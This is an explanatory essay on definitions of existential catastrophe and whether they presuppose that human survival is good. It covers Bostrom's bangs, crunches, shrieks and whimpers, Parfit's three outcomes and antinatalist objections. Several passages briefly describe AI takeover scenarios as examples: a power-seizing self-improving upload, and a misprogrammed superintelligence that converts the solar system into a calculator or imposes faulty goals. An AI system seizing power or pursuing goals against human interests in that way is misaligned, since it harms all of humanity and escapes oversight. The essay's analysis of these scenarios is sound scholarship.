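# How existential catastrophe is defined, and whether the definitions assume that human existence is good

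## What is meant by an existential catastrophe, and what is in dispute

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity prematurely or permanently ruins its prospects. Human extinction is the standard example. The usual definition goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which discusses outcomes that would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Almost nobody doubts that the violent death of eight billion people would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of all later generations would make the event far worse, make it no worse, or even count in its favour.

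### Risks, catastrophes and lesser disasters

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance, given the evidence available at the time, that such an event will happen. A risk can therefore exist even when the catastrophe is impossible. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because the outcome had some probability given what was known then.

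Bostrom defined existential risks by sorting disasters according to how many people they affect and how severely. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" covers crippling harm as well as death. For a single person, Bostrom's examples include a lifetime prison sentence and severe, permanent brain injury.

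The counterpart for humanity is a catastrophe that people survive but never recover from. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves lists cases that worry analysts of existential risk at least as much as extinction does. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most later people live badly. In a third, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any nearer. Bostrom's four categories (bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers) include both extinctions and ruined futures. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) presents extinction as only the most obvious way to destroy humanity's potential.

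A disaster can also be worldwide without being existential. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at 10 per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people today. Neither threshold determines whether a catastrophe is existential, because that depends on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade as endurable disasters, since humanity could eventually recover from them.

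*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the bar for existential catastrophe "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so consigns violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Bostrom did say that "endurable" means neither acceptable nor minor. Still, the objection has some basis, because drawing the line at permanence makes most sense to someone who already thinks that the long future holds most of what matters, which is a value judgement.

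### Whose extinction, and when

Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is premature, meaning that it comes well before physical limits would force it. Humanity will go extinct eventually in any case. Greaves points to the heat death of the universe, the remote state in which no usable energy remains. If humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allowed, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision.

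"Humanity" also needs a careful definition. If *Homo sapiens* evolved until biologists classed its descendants as a new species, our species would be gone without anything necessarily having gone wrong. Greaves applies the same reasoning to other kinds of successors, including artificial ones, provided they have the traits she thinks make humans special, which are intelligence and a high degree of sentience (the capacity to feel). Humanity would also continue if it had thriving settlements on other planets after the Earth became uninhabitable, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not count as a continuation, however well it was doing. Her best definition of an existential catastrophe as an extinction event is therefore the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

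Ord's usage is similarly broad, but he includes successors that are moral agents, whereas Greaves includes those whose lives can go well. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and that he counts any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to as part of "humanity".

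The broad usage of "humanity" can hide disagreement. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) observes that two people may both say they oppose human extinction although one wants *Homo sapiens* to survive and the other would welcome a "superior" species in its place. If "humanity" means our species, Torres argues, the person who favours replacement is a pro-extinctionist. This is a fair warning about wording, but writers on existential risk usually use the broad sense. That sense does not make the question of value any easier, since the lives of successors could be miserable too.

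### Some terms from value theory

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. A very crude one would rank outcomes only by how much pain they contain, with less pain ranked higher, so no outcome would rank above a lifeless planet.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, where welfare means how well a life goes for the person living it. Welfare is zero when a life is neither good nor bad for that person, and negative when it is bad for them. An outcome with ten billion people at level 5 (a sum of 50 billion) is therefore better than one with one billion people at level 20 (a sum of 20 billion).

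On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in one of the outcomes compared. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, then on the total view, other things equal, their decision leaves the world worse by one happy life. Someone with a person-affecting view will usually see no loss, since there is no child to miss anything. This conclusion depends on the further claim that causing a person to exist cannot benefit that person. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) thought that both the claim and its denial were defensible, which is one reason it is unclear what a person-affecting view implies about extinction.

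Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If value is measured in lives saved, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has the same expected value as saving 100 for certain.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of his book, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, and Torres, citing later psychological research, reports that most people do. The death tolls support that choice, since with eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion and the war that kills everyone only 80 million more.

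Parfit thought the difference between the two wars "very much greater" because of how much history could still lie ahead. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the whole of that possible history were a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second (five thousand years in a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds). The war that kills everyone eliminates the rest of that history, whereas the 99 per cent war does not, provided that the survivors rebuild. If they stayed at subsistence level for ever, the 99 per cent war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and the gap between the wars would shrink.

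The value of a billion years depends entirely on what happens in them. Parfit named two groups who would agree with him, for different reasons. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would point to the vast reduction in the possible sum. The second group cares little about this sum and would regret the loss of what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just world-wide community. They think the highest achievements of these kinds lie in future centuries.

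Both groups must assume that the future would be worth having. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people who could live on Earth if humanity survives for another 10 million years. On a utilitarian calculation, if their lives average +1 on the welfare scale, lowering the probability of losing that future by one in a million has an expected value of 500 million units. If their lives average −1, the same reduction does 500 million units of expected harm. The number of future people affects the size of the result, but not whether it is good or bad. This calculation matters less to people who care about ideal goods, but they too must think that future art and science are worth whatever suffering comes with them.

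Parfit does not argue in this passage that the average life will be good, though he knew that lives can be bad. Elsewhere in the book he imagines people whose lives, under sadistic tyrants, are "much worse than nothing", and he holds that more uncompensated suffering (roughly, suffering in lives that are not worth living) is always bad, with no limit to how bad the sum can become. He also examines a theory on which lives add value to an outcome only if they reach a certain quality. On that theory, an enormous future population with ten billion moderately good lives for every wretched one could be worse than no future people. Parfit counts this against the theory, at least where the required quality is not very low. He relies on intuition here, and the three outcomes give no independent reason to share it.

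### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Going extinct is the process, including its deaths and suffering, and being extinct is the state that follows, in which nobody exists. If a pandemic threatened to kill everyone, two people might agree that this would be bad, one solely because of the suffering and shortened lives, the other mainly because future generations would never exist. The first would think that the badness stops increasing when the last human dies, while the second, like Parfit, would think that it increases sharply at that point.

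The difference between objecting to how humanity ends and objecting to the absence of people is clearer in a gentle extinction than in a war. Suppose that everyone freely stopped having children, which Bostrom mentions but considers unlikely, and that the last generation lived out its days in comfort. Nobody would die early, so there would be little to object to in the process. Anyone who objects to the absence of people will still think this outcome nearly as bad as a war that kills everyone. Greaves also sets aside the harm of the process when she equates the value of humanity's future with the value the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. A philosophical pessimist, who believes that non-existence is preferable to existence, can abhor a violent end as much as anyone and still regard the empty world afterwards as an improvement.

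A parallel distinction applies to individual lives, between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing. It is central to the work of the South African philosopher David Benatar, the most prominent defender of antinatalism, the view that it is wrong, or always a harm, to bring new people into existence. Whether a life is worth continuing depends on what remains of it. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) illustrates this with numbers, so that someone whose remaining life would come to +100 loses by dying now, and someone whose remaining life would come to −100 gains. Whether a life is worth starting is a question about a person who does not exist, has no plans or attachments, and would not be deprived of anything by never existing. Benatar thinks the standard for starting a life is much higher than the standard for continuing one. A condition might be a good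 reason not to conceive a child who would have it, but fall far short of being a reason for a person who already has it to die.

Not everyone accepts separate standards for starting a life and continuing one. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposed that people may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replied in *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012) that this merely restates what needs explaining, which is why there is a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Benatar also maintains that even the best lives are very poor, yet that death is still bad because it annihilates people and deprives them of goods to come. Leak argues that if lives are that poor, most of them also fail the standard for continuing, and death would be good for most people. An optimistic outlook could raise someone from −20 to +10, but it could not make a life far below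 zero worth continuing. This is a serious problem for Benatar's combination of views, but anyone with a less bleak estimate of human life can still distinguish the two standards.

A lethal catastrophe kills living people and also prevents future people from being born. Living people's desire to go on living is strong evidence that killing them would be terrible, but much weaker evidence that it would be bad if nobody came after them.

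Greaves acknowledges that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. The answer depends largely on the choice of axiology and on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness. Some writers hold that, because of the harm humans do to other species, our early extinction would be a net gain even by total utilitarian standards. Yet each of these definitions includes extinction among the catastrophes from the outset. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that his definition of extinction disasters contains an implicit assumption "that it is not worse to be alive". This is a weaker version of what one may call the survival assumption, that humanity's continued existence is better than its extinction. It is therefore unclear whether philosophers who call extinction a catastrophe have found that it is one or assumed so when they chose the word.

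## Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers: Bostrom's classification of 2002

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, say that existential risk studies began as a unified field with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly warned about particular threats, such as nuclear weapons, and had worried about extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Bostrom put all such disasters into one class, together with futures in which humanity survives but falls far short of what it could have become. His categories therefore depend on some idea of what humanity ought to become.

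### The grid and the definition

Bostrom sorts risks into a grid of six cells by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). He puts the thinning of the ozone layer in the global, endurable cell. He marks the global, terminal cell with an X and calls the risks in it existential.

People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways to live with it. A terminal harm either annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose much of "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom thus measures crippling by what the victims want from life, but he counts annihilation as terminal whatever they wanted.

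Bostrom then defines an existential risk as one where an "adverse outcome" would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically damage its potential. This definition no longer mentions the victims' aspirations. Bostrom does not say here what the potential is for, so the reader has to infer it from his categories.

The grid has no axis for time. "Global" covers all of humankind and its successors, and only the word "terminal" conveys permanence. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) reproduces a later version of the grid, from a book that Bostrom co-edited in 2008. The widest scope in that version is "transgenerational", which covers every generation that could come to exist.

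### Bangs and crunches

Bostrom took the names of his categories from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending not with a bang but a whimper, and from the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the four definitions refer to "posthumanity" or a "posthuman civilization". By both terms he means a society that we might one day become, whose members, through technology, have much longer lives and much greater physical and intellectual capacities than ours.

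A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. Bostrom's rough ranking by probability starts with the misuse of nanotechnology, in which someone releases bacteria-sized, self-replicating robots that eat up the biosphere. Nuclear war comes next, and an engineered virus that spreads unnoticed before it kills is further down. The definition's only value judgement is that sudden extinction is always a disaster. Bostrom states the assumption behind this judgement separately, in a passage on voluntary extinction.

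In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but something permanently prevents humanity from developing into posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to extract. A world government under a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might stop technological progress and use surveillance or mind control to make itself permanent. The technical difficulties of reaching posthumanity might also prove too great, which Bostrom calls "technological arrest". In that scenario nobody does anything wrong and nothing gets worse. Bostrom accepts that, by this definition, humanity would have suffered an existential disaster if it had never developed technological civilisation.

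The definition of a crunch therefore assumes that posthumanity is so valuable that failing to reach it belongs in the same class as extinction. A society of ten billion people who lived in peace and good health, within the planet's means, for the next billion years would count as a crunch if they never went far beyond present technology, because they would never become posthuman. Cremer and Kemp (2024) use a case of this kind against Bostrom in *Democratising Risk*, though they direct it at "technological maturity", a term from his 2013 paper. Bostrom's own example of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* comes close to this case, since its citizens are mostly content, although their rulers have drugged and conditioned them into it.

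By the grid's standard, the contented society has suffered no terminal harm, because its people already live the sort of life they aspire to. One can call their history a catastrophe only by comparing it with possibilities that they do not want or have never considered.

That comparison reflects Bostrom's outlook, which Beard and Torres trace to transhumanism and to total utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much welfare as possible. On the total view, the shortfall is immense. Beard and Torres report that Bostrom estimated in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ biological humans per century. If lives in the two futures were equally good, ten billion people per century on Earth would produce one ten-trillionth as much welfare. On the transhumanist view, later lives could also be better in kind. In *Transhumanist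 Values*, Bostrom (2003) describes transhumanism as a movement that studies how technology could enhance human beings, and Beard and Torres quote his statement that its "core value" is the opportunity to explore transhuman and posthuman ways of being. Someone who holds neither view may think it a pity that the contented society never explored further, but has little reason to call its history a catastrophe.

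Cremer and Kemp go too far when they suggest that Bostrom's definition makes this society morally equivalent to extinction in a nuclear war. Two events can share a category without being equally bad, as death and lifetime imprisonment do in the grid. However, Bostrom's rule of thumb for action, maxipok, makes no distinction between existential disasters. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Suppose a policy made contented stagnation one percentage point less likely and extinction 0.9 points more likely. An okay outcome would become 0.1 points more likely, so maxipok would favour the policy. Bostrom does not present the rule as absolute, and this case is a good reason not to treat it that way.

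*Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom's lists and typologies for letting many of his assumptions pass "unmarked and unargued". This is only half true of bangs, since he marks the assumption but does not argue for it. It is entirely true of crunches, where he never mentions that the value of posthumanity is open to question.

### Shrieks and whimpers

A shriek is an outcome in which some form of posthumanity arises but is "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer) keeps improving its own intelligence, getting better at it each time, and soon has enough power to stop anyone else from doing the same. The world then reflects one egoist's preferences. In another scenario, an intolerant world government decides to realise only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain.

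Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, but he thinks his examples would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. They may, but he defines a shriek by comparing the outcome with the best that was possible, not with an empty world. A posthuman civilisation of many happy people could therefore be a shriek if a vastly better one had been within reach. A world of torment could be a shriek too, and Bostrom says that the upload's world might at worst be "worse than worthless". Extinction beforehand would have prevented a good future in the first case and a terrible one in the second. If some shrieks are worse than worthless, some ways of surviving are worse than extinction, and the classification does not separate them from other shrieks.

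A whimper also begins with a posthuman civilisation. The civilisation then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things we value disappear completely or survive only to a minuscule degree. In Bostrom's main scenario, this happens through natural selection. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than biological humans. Some, which he calls "hobbyists", would spend part of their resources on activities that bring no competitive advantage, while others would spend everything on growth. If the two groups started with equal numbers, and hobbyists increased by 80 per cent in each period and their rivals by 100 per cent, hobbyists would make up about half of one per cent of the population after fifty periods.

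With near-perfect property rights, the hobbyists would keep what they had, but their share of the whole would shrink. Without such rights, they would probably die out. Play might vanish, and the remaining activities might involve no consciousness. Bostrom suggests that the only escape may be a single highest authority, such as a democratic world government, that could reverse the direction of selection by taxing the non-hobbyists.

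"The things we value" are the things that people value now. If a civilisation lost consciousness, most people would agree that something terrible had happened, since nobody would be left to enjoy anything. Conscious successors who lost interest in music and friendship but found their own pursuits just as rewarding are a less obvious case. Bostrom's wording means judging them by our present values. Philosophical pessimists would deny that even the loss of consciousness was terrible, because it would also end pain.

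Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. That figure covers all four categories, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction. People with different values would also disagree about which events it includes.

### Cases on the boundaries

A badly programmed superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than any human, appears among both the bangs and the shrieks. In the bang, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, it takes over the world and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it. In a note, Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this could count as a "whimper", but he almost certainly meant "crunch", because the note belongs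 to his list of crunches. The case would be a crunch only if the machine were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, and otherwise it would be a shriek.

This note makes the giant calculator harder to classify. If a sufficiently capable machine can be a form of posthumanity, then intelligent life from Earth has arguably not gone extinct, and the supposed bang looks like a shriek. Bostrom could answer that posthumans are beings we might become, and that nobody becomes the calculator. Either classification leaves open whether the machine's existence has any value.

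If hostile aliens with better technology conquered a humanity that had spread across many galaxies, the conquest would take so long that Bostrom calls it a whimper, although being conquered does not fit the word "evolving" well. He also classifies vacuum decay by how long the destruction would take. In this hypothetical process, space itself falls into a lower energy state, and the change destroys everything it reaches. It would be a bang if a particle accelerator on Earth set it off today, but a whimper if aliens set it off in the territory of an intergalactic civilisation.

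Some slow extinctions fit none of Bostrom's categories. If human fertility declined gradually until nobody was left, and posthumanity had never arisen, the extinction would be too slow to be a bang. It would not be a crunch, because no human life would continue, or a shriek or whimper, because both require posthumanity. Bostrom leaves the gradual loss of fertility off his list of bangs because he thinks it too unlikely, and does not mention its slowness, so he may have meant "relatively sudden" loosely.

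Humanity might also last until it had exhausted every resource in the part of the universe it could reach. Bostrom, like Greaves, does not count this as a catastrophe, and he says it may be the best we can hope for. It is not a whimper, because humanity would have realised a good part of its potential. Humanity would still go extinct, as it would in a bang, so on his account early extinction differs because of what it prevents. Pessimists dispute whether it prevents something good.

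In the last case, a smooth transition to posthumanity takes place, but not for eighty years. Almost everyone now alive will have died by then, barring a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread freezing of bodies for later revival. If a desirable posthuman world is one that includes as many of us as possible, this transition is a shriek. Bostrom adds in a note that, on the same view, the 150,000 deaths that then occurred every day were already part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster. If "desirable" makes no special reference to people now alive, the delay is a minor matter. Bostrom calls the choice between these views a profound problem of axiology and leaves it unresolved.

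The choice between these two meanings of "desirable" can have large practical consequences. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people, who will otherwise die of other causes, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting to reach superintelligence. Someone who mainly wanted to protect all future generations would be far more willing to wait.

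### The passage on voluntary extinction

Bostrom's remark about the value of existence comes partway through his list of bangs, under the catch-all heading "Something unforeseen". There he also mentions some dangers that he thinks are too improbable to list separately, including supernovae, supervolcanoes and various religious doomsdays. He then discusses the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters want people to stop having children, and the hypothesis that humanity will one day become "illuminated" and either commit collective suicide or stop reproducing. He thinks this is unlikely but asks how to classify it.

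If it really were better not to exist, Bostrom writes, "we should not count this scenario as an existential disaster". He mentions two people who held that it is better, but replies to neither. In the Greek myth, Silenus, a companion of the god Dionysus, tells King Midas that the best thing for human beings is never to have been born. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argued for a similar conclusion, although his system gave him reasons not to recommend suicide. Bostrom says that his definition of bangs implicitly assumes "that it is not worse to be alive", and that "erroneous collective suicide" is an existential risk, though an extremely improbable one.

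The words "this scenario" refer to voluntary extinction, but Bostrom's exception more plausibly covers all bangs. His next sentence is about the definition of bangs in general, and his reason does not depend on choice. If an empty world is better, it is better whether people die out by agreement or an asteroid kills them. On this reading, if the pessimists are right, an asteroid that killed everyone would not be an existential disaster either. It would still be horrifying because of the deaths, but the absence of later generations would not make it any worse.

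This reading seems to conflict with the general definition of existential risk, which appears to cover any outcome that annihilates intelligent life. But the definition specifies an "adverse" outcome, and if that word is taken literally, it excludes an extinction that made things better. The remark about bangs would then only make this exclusion explicit. By contrast, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which replaced the four categories with new ones, counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even if some theories of value would rate it as relatively benign.

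If it were better not to exist, this exception would mean that maxipok, taken literally, favours extinction over stagnation. Extinction would be an okay outcome because it would not be an existential disaster, but a stagnant human society would still be a disaster, since Bostrom makes no exception for crunches. He surely did not intend this result, which arises because he makes an exception for only one category.

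The movement is also a poor example of the belief that it is better not to exist, because its main argument is that humans are ruining the rest of life on Earth. A supporter could think human lives are delightful for the people living them and still want humanity to die out. "Better not to exist" might mean better for the people themselves, as Silenus thought, or better for the world as a whole, and Bostrom does not say which he means. If he means only the people themselves, his assumption does not address the movement's argument.

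Bostrom implies that a unanimous choice of extinction can be a mistake when he calls some collective suicides "erroneous". Suppose that everyone alive came to agree with Schopenhauer and acted on it. Their extinction would be an existential disaster if Schopenhauer was wrong, however sincere and well informed they were, but not if he was right. Bostrom thus treats the value of existence as something all of humanity could be wrong about, whereas in the grid he measured crippling harm by people's own aspirations. Since risk for Bostrom depends on what people know at the time, the suicide of convinced pessimists would be an existential risk even if pessimism were true, as long as they could not be certain of it.

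If people can be wrong to choose extinction, they can also be wrong to continue. On Silenus's view, a humanity that survived for a billion years would have made that mistake on an enormous scale, but none of the four categories covers it. Bostrom comes closer to allowing for it in a footnote to his 2013 paper, where he says that humanity would ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the fairly unlikely case that long deliberation led us to prefer a quick end. He warns against using those means by mistake, but doesn't warn that failing to use them could also be a mistake.

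### "Not worse" and "better"

Bostrom states only the weak version of the survival assumption. Let V be the value of humanity's future if it survives, and let an empty future have a value of zero. The weak version is that V is at least zero, and the strong version is that V is greater than zero. Suppose the future would contain five billion lives at +10 and five billion at −10. On the total view, V is then exactly zero. It is not worse that these people live, so Bostrom's condition holds and a sudden extinction is a bang. But no value would be lost with this future, and the only harm would be to people already alive.

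The distinction matters even though an exact balance is very unlikely, because the same thing can happen without any balance on a person-affecting view. Suppose existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. Then it is not worse for future people to exist, so the weak version is true. But it is not better for them either, so none of them loses anything if they never exist.

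Bostrom also moves from whether it is better not to exist to whether it is worse "to be alive". These questions differ because a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting. Benatar could accept that most living people are better off staying alive than dying, and still deny that anything is lost when a generation has no children. If the assumption is about people already alive, it gives them a reason not to commit collective suicide but no reason to reproduce.

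Bostrom claims only that the assumption is necessary for bangs to be disasters. But one of his reasons for giving existential risks special attention is that, if we take the welfare of future generations into account, the harm "is multiplied by another factor", whose size depends on how far we discount future benefits. Future generations can add to the harm of extinction only if their welfare would be positive on balance. If V is zero they add nothing, and if V is negative their absence offsets some of the harm. Bostrom therefore relies here on the strong version of the assumption, which he does not argue for in the paper.

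## Definitions that count extinction as a catastrophe whatever its value

In 2002, Bostrom accepted that humanity's voluntary extinction would be no disaster if it were better not to exist. His 2013 paper drops this exception and counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, leaving open whether it would be bad. He now assumes that survival is worth having when he argues for preventing catastrophes, rather than in the definition, so readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

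### The four classes of 2013

In the new wording, an existential risk is one that could cause the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or do drastic and lasting damage to its "potential for desirable future development". Bostrom sorts these risks by their relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation is capable of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A mature civilisation could, for example, quickly colonise space with self-replicating probes or run conscious minds on computers if it chose, but it doesn't have to do either to count as mature.

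| Class | Definition | Subclasses | Closest category of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity goes extinct before reaching technological maturity | None | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unconsummated realisation, ephemeral realisation | Shriek, and some whimpers |
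| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them permanently | None | Other whimpers |

An asteroid that killed everyone this century would be an example of human extinction. Stagnation takes several forms. In an unrecovered collapse, a nuclear war might destroy most of our technology, and the survivors might lack some resource they needed to rebuild it. In plateauing, progress levels off far below maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime uses surveillance and mind-altering chemicals to block change. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers until humanity dies out. Bostrom doubts that the cycle could last long, because its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation each time without ever killing everyone. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of breaking the pattern, the pattern would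 have about a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty cycles.

A realisation is flawed if humanity achieves only a small part of the value it could have achieved and has no feasible way to put this right. It is unconsummated if humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich and capable civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth. An ephemeral realisation starts well but is bound to decay, perhaps because humanity has permanently split into rival factions. Subsequent ruination also follows a good start, but it was not inevitable from the outset. It might happen because hostile aliens arrive, for instance.

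The paper does not explain how these classes correspond to the 2002 categories, but the examples make most of the correspondences clear, though inexact. A bang had to be relatively sudden, whereas human extinction only has to come before maturity, so it now includes a slow decline in fertility, which fitted none of the old categories. Extinction after maturity could have been a bang but is now a subsequent ruination. A crunch meant never reaching posthumanity, so a society of long-lived, enhanced people who stopped well short of maximum control over nature would not have been a crunch, but in 2013 it counts as permanent stagnation. The whimpers now fall into different classes. Bostrom treats harmful competition among machine intelligences as a cause of ephemeral realisation, and conquest by aliens as subsequent ruination.

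He also redrew his grid. Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and scope runs from one person to all or almost all future generations, which he calls "pan-generational". Existential risks are both crushing and pan-generational. Torres fairly objected that the scope scale in an earlier version mixed space with time, and the new grid has the same problem. A mutation in a person's sperm or egg cells affects one individual at first but can pass down many generations. Ageing kills everybody, but the population continues. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that the word "permanent" was redundant in the earlier version, because a harm to every generation that could exist is already permanent.

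The grid also puts an empty future and a future of endless torment in the same cell, a limitation that matters more for the value of survival. Bostrom observes in a note that, on some theories, certain states are much worse than death, and that one could extend the severity axis to include "hellish" harms, but he does not pursue the idea.

### A catastrophe that might be good

Bostrom defines human extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, but recognising a flawed realisation or a subsequent ruination requires knowing which futures are good. He concludes that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept, like democracy. A jar of sterile pebbles is clearly not a democracy, but deciding whether a particular state is one may require a value judgement.

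He accepts that extinction can therefore be an existential catastrophe without being bad. In his view, the meaning of the term does not guarantee that such a catastrophe would be bad, or that people ought to make one less likely. One catastrophe might be beneficial because it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Extinction just before a permanent regime of torture would be an example.

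The extinction is good only because of the particular future it prevents, so this is not a concession to philosophical pessimism. He may not have had pessimism in mind either when he remarked that some theories would rate certain extinctions as relatively benign. The remark follows a passage about whether a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after we had gone, so he may have been thinking of a worthy successor, but his wording also covers Schopenhauer's view. If Schopenhauer was right and everyone died painlessly tonight, this would be an existential catastrophe under the 2013 definition, even though it would be good. It would not have been an existential disaster under the 2002 definition, at least if the exception for voluntary extinction extended to all bangs.

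That is an odd use of "catastrophe", and it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the paper, where Bostrom describes a risk as "a prospect that is negatively evaluated". For a pessimist, painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe, but the chance of it would not be an existential risk. Treating both expressions as technical terms avoids the confusion, but most readers will still assume that a catastrophe is bad, even though the definition leaves that open.

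Bostrom extends the idea of risk to include uncertainty about values. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting any being that matters morally, and we do not know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. We have a reason to prevent the event, because it might be bad and is certainly not good. This reasoning does not apply to extinction for anyone who takes pessimism seriously, because they think extinction might be either bad or good.

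### The survival assumption in the argument for prevention

The case for reducing existential risk depends on a view about the value of the future, and Bostrom states his at the start. He supposes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also supposes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. He presents this as a simplified version of one important class of theories and does not argue that it is correct.

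He then estimates how many lives are at stake. Like Parfit, he assumes that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and he adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly a hundred years each. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) therefore has an expected value of 10⁸ lives, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

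If most future minds run on computers spread across the accessible universe, Bostrom puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considers reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. On these numbers, the reduction is worth 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, apparently by mistake. Either number is far larger than the eight billion people now alive.

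As with Sagan's 500 trillion people, the result depends on the premise about the value of lives. The calculation requires that lives be good on average, which is a stronger premise than that they are "usually" good. If nine lives in ten were worth +1 and the tenth was worth −10, lives would usually be good, but their average value would be −0.1, and ten million billion of them would have a total value of minus a million billion.

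Bostrom says little to support the assumption that future lives would have positive value. He suggests that they could be considerably better than the average life today, which is often spoiled by disease, poverty, injustice and biological limitations. But a pessimist who thinks that even comfortable lives are bad will not accept this possibility as evidence that future lives would be good. Later, when he imagines quadrillions of future people offering the present generation astronomical sums to take more care, he simply describes them as happy. He also mentions reasons for preserving humanity that do not depend on adding up welfare, such as loyalty to a shared human project, but these do not support the figures for the value of future lives.

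Bostrom concludes from the figures that reducing existential risk should be a dominant aim whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. His rule of thumb is still maxipok, which is to make an okay outcome as likely as possible. He contrasts this with maximin, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate the possibility of extinction, since a vacuum collapse starting in a remote galaxy could reach us at any moment. Under maximin we should therefore all start partying, because we should choose whatever would be best if the end were near.

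The 2013 definition removes an anomaly in the old rule by never counting extinction or stagnation as an okay outcome. Under the 2002 definition, if pessimism was true, extinction could be okay while stagnation was still a disaster. A pessimist can now accept the definition of existential catastrophe and reject maxipok without contradiction, because maxipok is good advice only if the outcomes we would avoid by following it are worse than the alternatives.

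### The values behind technological maturity

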